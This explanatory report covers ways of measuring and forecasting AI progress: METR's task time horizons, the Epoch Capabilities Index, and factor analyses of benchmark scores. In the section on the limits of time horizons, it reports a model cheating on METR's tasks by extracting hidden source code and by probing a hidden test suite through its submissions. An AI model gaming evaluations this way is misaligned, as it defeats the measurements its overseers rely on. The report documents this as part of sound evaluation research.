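# Estimating AI progress without task time horizons: benchmark indices, developer speed-up, computing power, expert forecasts and economic data

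## What is being estimated, and why time horizons are not enough

Estimating AI progress means measuring how fast artificial intelligence systems are improving and forecasting where that improvement will lead. National policymakers, investors and the heads of AI laboratories use these estimates. The best-known measure is the task time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart has circulated widely since. Forecasters also use benchmark scores, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, computing power, expert judgement and economic data.

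### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks how fast AI is progressing may want to know how fast capability is rising now, when it will reach a defined level (such as an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company), or how it will affect work, research and the economy. These effects depend on more than capability, since firms have to buy the systems, reorganise around them and trust them.

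Forecasts of AI progress can differ by decades depending on the question asked. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate targets. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires economic deployment as well as capability, was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may come from wording, since, according to the review, the framing of a question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

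Readers also use findings about the current rate of progress to predict dates. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put recent progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at roughly twice its earlier pace. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz recounts that many people revised their forecasts in response and complains that they often use "timelines" to refer to different milestones. To get a date from a pace, a forecaster has to choose a milestone and assume how the pace will continue.

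### Benchmarks, trends and doubling times

Most evidence on the current rate of AI progress comes from frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence when their developers release or finish them. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores have a maximum, and once the best models come near it, their scores are too close to distinguish them. Researchers call this saturation, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach it within two years of release.

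Designers respond with harder tests, sometimes by keeping only the problems that current models fail. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) object that this selection biases the comparison with humans. They add that a series of short-lived tests provides no common scale for models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 (2025).

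Forecasters need a common scale because they want to extrapolate, that is, to fit a curve to past measurements and extend it into the future. If a quantity grows by a constant percentage, its growth is exponential and one number describes it: the doubling time, the period in which it grows twofold. With a doubling time $d$, the time needed to get from a present value $C_0$ to a target $C$ is

$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

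Suppose that in January 2027 a model has a time horizon of 2 hours, and we want to forecast when models will reach 128 hours, a little over three working weeks. That takes six doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would reach 128 hours after 42 months, in July 2030, and at four months per doubling, after 24 months, in January 2029. An error in the starting value matters less. If the true horizon in January 2027 is only 1 hour, one more doubling is needed, which moves the slower forecast to February 2031.

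Forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 128 hours in about 33 months. All the doublings together, however many there are, take no more than 70 months, so the curve passes every finite length before the end of 2032. Forecasters call this kind of growth superexponential. Few people would take the end of such a curve literally, but it explains how two forecasters can agree about the past and still make very different forecasts.

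### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks include identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about 3 seconds, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, which takes about 8 hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, but estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

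Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each model the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The fit gives $\beta$ and $h$. When $t$ equals $h$, the term in brackets is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

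GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that horizons would reach 167 hours, a month of human work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also saw signs that growth had sped up since 2024, and later accounts of the chart give a doubling time of about four months. At an 80% success rate, the horizons are four to six times shorter but double almost as fast.

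A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the model usually finishes those it completes several times faster. The person in this comparison is a new hire or freelance contractor who knows nothing of the project, rather than an experienced employee, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current figures. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

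### Where the measure runs out

In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger suite with more long tasks and re-estimated 14 models on it. The new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. The time horizon was meant to remain useful after other benchmarks saturated, but by May, fourteen months after it was introduced, the best models were close to saturating the new suite as well. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. The fitted curve needs enough tasks on both sides of the point where a model fails half the time, and with only five tasks on one side, a single extra success can shift the estimate substantially.

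Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. How METR treats such attempts decides the result:

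| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than four doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still had to judge how capable the model was, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

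METR has since lengthened the suite again. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the older suite. Each extension costs more than the last, because longer tasks are expensive to time with human testers and open-ended ones need a person to judge the result.

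Even if time horizons were measured perfectly, it would be unclear how they correspond to the capability levels that people want to forecast. The main milestone of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the Automated Coder, an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group had used METR's horizons to estimate when this milestone will arrive. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls that method serviceable but hugely weak, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If horizons double every four months, requiring a horizon of ten years rather than one month moves the forecast back by more than two years. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, which can move the date by much more.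 The group has therefore added forecasts based on programmers' speed-up and on revenue.

### Whether difficulty can be expressed as time

Some critics reject human time as a measure of difficulty because it can be a poor proxy. Copying out an old ledger takes weeks but little thought, while a proof may depend on one idea that a mathematician has in a minute or never has. The limits that slow people down, such as a small working memory, may also not be the ones that stop an AI. If so, a trend in hours is weak evidence of when AI will manage work that is hard for reasons other than the time it takes people.

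METR addresses the ledger example by counting only coherent pieces of work that nobody could trivially split up. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The proof example is harder to address, and no rule about splitting tasks resolves it.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to test how well the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. It uses item response theory, a family of models from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. METR's method assumes that the relation between human time and AI difficulty is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Fithian allowed it to bend. He found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30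 is thus much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Time horizons therefore overstated some of the progress models made while crossing the 2-to-30-minute range. For the longer tasks that frontier models now attempt, Fithian's result is more consistent with METR's assumption.

METR's most direct reply is an analysis of what it calls messiness. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work awkward, such as a novel situation, limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks. But their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is decent evidence that messiness lowers performance without slowing its improvement, but only over a narrow range of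 messiness. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the approach to benchmarks from other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons, though METR describes the data for many of the benchmarks as less robust. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its evidence therefore supports the claim that AI capability is rising exponentially in many fields, but gives much less support to describing what AI can do with a single number of hours.

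Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the growth rate as well. Using published figures on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, he argues that horizons on real research work are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. This growth comparison covers only four months at one company, and it uses projections from METR's data rather than METR's own measurements. Still, it provides evidence about messy work, which METR's original tasks covered least.

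The November update partly fits his complaint. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and nobody yet knows how far those gains carry over to work that depends on judgement.

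Forecasters therefore look for evidence that does not depend on how long tasks take humans. Some of it is hard for outsiders to check. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR used interviews, informal staff polls and benchmark scores that cover unreleased models (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The table lists the main alternatives with their inputs.

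| Method | What it takes as input | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Models' scores on many benchmarks, merged into one number per model | How fast capability is rising now |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Index scores that include unreleased models, interviews, staff polls | How fast capability is rising now, at one company |
| Developer speed-up | Surveys, experiments and judgement on how much faster programmers work with AI | When AI will reach a named level |
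| Computing power | Estimates of the computation a given level requires, with trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms | When AI will reach a named level |
| Expert surveys and panels | Probability judgements from researchers and proven forecasters | When AI will reach a named level, and what effects it will have |
| Economic data | AI companies' revenue, prices, output across the economy | What effects AI is having; indirectly, how fast capability is rising |

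## Combining many benchmarks into one score: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend over several years. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

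Part of the rise from 5% may come from corrections to the benchmark. In June 2026, after finding errors across FrontierMath, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a set of 43. But scores climbed fast on the corrected set too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved about 75% of it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, solved 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026).

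Tier 4 could therefore rank the best models for little more than a year. Very hard benchmarks also can't distinguish between older models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. The paper, which Google DeepMind funded and its researchers wrote with colleagues at Epoch, introduces a way to put many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch uses the same approach for its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

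### Capability, difficulty and slope

The approach resembles item response theory. If pupils sit different exams but some of them sit both, the results of those few show how much harder one exam is than the other, and the examiner can then place every pupil on the same scale. Ho and colleagues treat AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams. They give the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

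$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is its slope, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function that METR also uses. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. METR's formula has the same shape, but Ho and colleagues don't use data on how long tasks take humans. They infer difficulty only from the models' scores.

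The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is high when a benchmark's problems are all about equally hard and low when they range from easy to very hard. In *Methodology*, its documentation of the index, Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an index value of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

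### An invented example

Suppose that benchmark A has a difficulty of 140, benchmark B has a difficulty of 165, and both have a slope of 0.2. All the numbers in this example are invented. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Model's capability | Score on A (difficulty 140) | Score on B (difficulty 165) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 88% | 5% |
| 165 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 73% |

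For the model at 130, the difference from A's difficulty is −10. Multiplying by 0.2 gives −2, and $\sigma(-2)$ is 12%. The models at 165 and 170 are less than half a percentage point apart on A, so luck would decide which did better on a test of 100 questions. They are 23 percentage points apart on B.

In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, and this is where overlap between benchmarks matters. Suppose we know only that one model scored 88% on A and 5% on B. The inverse of the logistic function is the logarithm of the odds, which turns 88% into about 2 and 5% into about −3. The gap in difficulty is then

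$$D_B - D_A = \frac{\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} - \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}}{0.2} \approx \frac{2-(-3)}{0.2} = 25$$

Now we can compare models that have no benchmark in common. If we set A's difficulty at 140, a model that scores 12% on A has a capability of 130, and a model that scores 73% on B has a capability of 170, which is 40 points higher. This calculation assumes that we know the slopes. If we also had to estimate B's slope, we would need more than one model tested on both benchmarks. Researchers want many such models because real scores are noisy.

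### Fitting the model to real scores

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To keep enough overlap, they dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources, whose set-ups vary.

The program estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, 255 numbers in all. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these values to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. It does not use release dates or training computation, so the method does not build in a steady rise over time.

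Many sets of values fit the scores equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is halved and every slope is doubled. To fix one set of values, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65.

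For the public index, Epoch now uses a Bayesian version of the model, which gives a range of plausible values for each unknown. Epoch starts from broad assumptions, such as that all capabilities within a very wide range are equally likely. A sampling program then draws thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, choosing combinations more often if they fit the scores well. An AI model's index value is the average of its draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those draws and has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the assumptions hold.

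This version also handles noise differently. In the original fit, an error of 5 percentage points counts the same whether the expected score is 50% or 98%. Epoch now assumes that scores vary most around 50%, with a standard deviation of

$$2 s_b \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score and $s_b$ is the noise at 50%, which Epoch estimates separately for each benchmark. If a benchmark's noise is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after rescaling, lie between 10% and 90%. Scores near 0 or 100% fit too wide a range of capabilities to place a model by themselves.

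Finally, Epoch converts the results to a more convenient scale. It gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a value of 130 and GPT-5 (medium), from August 2025, a value of 150:

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

The two numbers are arbitrary, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water in Celsius. The scale has no maximum. The two models with these scores have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

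Because Epoch fits all the data together, new benchmark scores can shift the index values of older models. In July 2026 the index was 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (2026). By early September Epoch's values were 161.6 and 162.5. A difference of a point or two between values from different months may therefore not reflect a difference in capability.

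### How fast the frontier has risen

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models at the time of their release rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the public index, it is roughly 13 points a year, because Epoch later set 20 points between two models that are about 0.84 units apart in the paper.

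The researchers then extended the line by three years, to October 2028. At 0.55 units a year, the gain would be 1.65 units, although the caption of their chart puts it at 1.8, or twice the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They expect the frontier to reach around 4.4 units. They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Slower growth in computing power could leave capability below the line, and AI systems that help with AI research could push it above.

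To test this kind of forecast on past data, the researchers fitted a line to data up to the autumn of 2024 and compared it with the following year. The line was slightly too low. They chose that date because it was about the hardest one for their method. In September 2024 OpenAI had released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and every model that later advanced the frontier was of this kind. The small error is therefore encouraging, but this was only one test over one year, and their forecast covers three years.

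Epoch AI puts the rise of the public index since September 2024 at 14 points a year, a figure based on reasoning models alone. The best models without reasoning, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, form a separate series that rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. The table gives values for models from both series, as they stood in early September 2026:

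| Model | Release | ECI | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

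In another edition of the index, GPT-4 scores 125.7. The 0.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 gives little reason to rank one above the other, because the intervals are wide. The uncertainty is much larger where data are sparse. For example, Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Epoch also warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

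GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that by mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 173.4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 169.8. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5 would have reached about 168 by then. Fable 5.2 is about 5 points above that line, while the intervals for the top models in the table extend only about 3 points to either side. But one model above the line is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

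### Turning an index value back into scores

An index value means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain of 10 points should be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. In the formula, equal gains multiply a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, which is about 7.4 for a 10-point gain when the slope is 0.2. This property depends on the S-shaped curve the researchers assumed. If real scores follow a different curve, equal gains on the index need not represent equal progress.

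Putting an index value back into the formula with a benchmark's difficulty and slope gives the expected score on that benchmark. Epoch AI has done this for three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The models' actual scores show how harder benchmarks become informative as models near the top of easier ones. GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 solved 87% of OTIS Mock AIME and 25% of FrontierMath.

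The curves show the average score at a given index value, and individual models can be far from it. In the edition of the index that Epoch used for these curves, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its basic setting all had values of about 138, but they scored 53%, 56% and 36% on OTIS Mock AIME. To find out how a model will do on a particular kind of problem, it is therefore better to test it on such problems than to rely on its index value.

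The same conversion gives a rough idea of how long a benchmark will remain useful. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the best models will go from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, and in about two and a half years on one with WeirdML's. This agrees with Epoch's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Ho and colleagues also related capability to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, close to the recent pace on METR's chart. Their forecast for October 2028 implies a horizon of 17 weeks, with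 a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. No one has been able to check the relation at horizons nearly that long.

### How the choice of benchmarks affects the index

The index avoids saturation only as long as someone keeps producing harder benchmarks, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* (2025) describes it as "saturation-proof". Epoch gives a model a value only if it has four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on every benchmark would get none. The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate while most models still score near zero on it, and Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones.

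The index also depends on which benchmarks are included. Item response theory normally uses results on individual questions, but these are not available for many AI benchmarks, so the researchers used average scores for whole benchmarks. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They also say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A model that is excellent in one narrow field may get a low index score, and the researchers acknowledge that describing a model's capability with one number is a simplification.

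Developers can also distort the scores by publishing only a model's best results, or by training it specifically to do well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch counters selective publication by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. This helps less with models trained for a benchmark, because they will score well whoever runs the test. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open and proprietary models.

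### Why the index gives no date for full automation

On a linear scale, the time until the frontier reaches a target value $C^*$ is

$$T = \frac{C^* - C_0}{r}$$

where $C_0$ is the present value and $r$ is the yearly gain. The index provides 173.4 for $C_0$ and about 14 for $r$. Nobody knows which value of $C^*$ would correspond to an AI that can do all the work people do. If it were 200, the formula would give a little under two years, and if it were 250, about five and a half. Both targets are invented, and the benchmark scores give no reason to prefer one to the other. Epoch fits the index to AI models alone, so no point on the scale represents a human professional.

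A human score on the index would not be enough to set the target either. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are often unrealistic and cover far less than the full range of economically useful tasks. The index also leaves out speed and price, which affect whether a firm would replace a person with an AI.

In November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including the two then at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The result comes from a single employer, but it shows that a model can lead the index and still not meet the requirements of an ordinary research job. To use the index to forecast when models will meet those requirements, a forecaster has to judge from other evidence how much higher they would have to score.

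## Does one number measure capability?

An index that merges many benchmarks into one score assumes that models differ mainly along one dimension. If models that are better at mathematics are usually also better at coding and science questions, a single score loses little information. If these abilities improve separately, the score depends on the mix of benchmarks, and a change in the mix can look like a change in capability.

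Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of this agreement reflects the models' age. Models from different years differ on almost any task, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, so correlations are higher for benchmarks that span a long period with sparse data.

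### How factor analysis counts abilities

Psychologists study human intelligence with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many test scores. A benchmark's loading on a factor is how strongly its scores depend on that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings.

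Suppose four benchmarks each have a loading of 0.8 on the general factor. Every pair should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the two coding benchmarks among them correlate at 0.85, the general factor leaves 0.21 of that correlation unexplained, and a second factor that only those two share could account for it.

Adding a factor nearly always improves the fit a little, because some correlations arise by chance. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis. They generate random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in the random data.

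Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. In the data behind the ECI, the first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it resembles an average score. The second component captured barely more variation than it would in random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

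This second component is small, but it matters for forecasting. Epoch AI considers two explanations for why the first component dominates. There may be one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or there may be many unrelated abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both cases. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models are not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI takes as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, broad progress will last only as long as developers keep paying for it, and a skill that nobody trains for may not improve along with the index.

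### Two tests that disagree

Forecasters care especially about benchmarks that imitate paid work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, investigated whether four such benchmarks measure anything distinct from general test-taking ability. One is GDPval, a set of professional assignments. The others test command-line work and multi-step tool use. Zhu compared the four with eight benchmarks of academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction-following.

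The scores came from the 6 July 2026 version of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all the models itself. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main tests use only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the failures along with the successes.

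In the structural test, one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, equivalent to the variation of 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks. The threshold, set using random data, was 1.79. The next component was equivalent to 0.91 benchmarks, below its threshold of 1.57. Zhu then removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. Again only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. They did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, but the rule fixed in advance did not support using three.

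For the predictive test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The models' average score on those eleven explained 77.1% of the variation, and three factors explained 80.8%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1. The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better on average.

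The two tests disagree because the structural test is harder to pass. It requires a second factor larger than any that random data of the same shape would produce, which is demanding with only 96 configurations. The predictive test requires only a small but consistent improvement. The scores therefore seem to contain more than one dimension, but the extra ones are small and not specifically economic.

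Even this modest advantage depends on the prediction method. It held for the two linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for two methods based on decision trees. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors and did not run the harder test of leaving out all four at once.

### Individual questions, and people as test-takers

Zhu used one score per benchmark, whereas Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) used answers to individual questions on six benchmarks, from a leaderboard of more than 4,000 open models. They compared six possible structures of ability and preferred one with a strong general factor and a separate, smaller factor for each benchmark. Given one right and one wrong answer, this structure would give the right one a higher probability of being correct about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the general factor alone. A structure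 with six independent abilities also reached 95%, but did not explain the correlations between benchmarks.

Some pairs of questions remained correlated whichever structure the researchers used. Each such pair provides less information than two independent questions, so a score that includes many of these pairs is less precise than one based on the same number of independent questions.

The choice of structure matters most at the top of the ranking. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, after controlling for their size, how developers had tuned them and who had submitted them. The resulting order was similar to the leaderboard's, with a correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there. But only one model from its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Many entries on this leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, so models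 are probably more tightly bunched at its top than at the frontier. Still, the result is a reason to trust an index more for comparing generations of models than for choosing between two leading ones.

A single dimension describes humans much less well. Most people score almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can reproduce both patterns. In the summer of 2026, researchers rebuilt the ECI with human test-takers and four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long multi-step tasks and older question-answering tests. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists on multi-step tasks, and below human experts on puzzles.

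This four-axis version predicted left-out scores better than a single axis did. However, the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and their program found several incompatible solutions. They had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new releases tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, so the dates when models would overtake those groups shifted by months or years.

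A single factor can dominate language models' benchmark scores even if the models are "jagged", that is, strong at some tasks and weak at similar ones. The *ADELE technical blog*, written by researchers who prefer to define a set of abilities in advance, objects that jagged models can't have only one to three underlying capabilities. But if a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the general factor, the factor explains 64% of the variation in its scores, and the other 36% can come from strengths and weaknesses particular to each model.

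### How well a few factors predict unseen tasks

The best defence of a compact scale is that it can predict a model's scores on new tasks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used most of the models to learn about the questions. They then gave each remaining model 16 questions, choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers, and predicted its scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted. The average error was less than 7 percentage points.

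Their method used a general ability and three further ones. When they chose all the questions in advance, a method with a single ability did about as well with up to 32 questions, and the further abilities helped when there were more. So a single number is a good first approximation, and improving on it takes a fair amount of data.

Krumdick and colleagues already knew from other models how hard the 112 tasks were. Their result shows that a model's answers on some tasks predict its scores on other tasks of known difficulty. It is weaker evidence that an index will predict performance on a new kind of work, for which nobody has such data. They left reasoning models out of the main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

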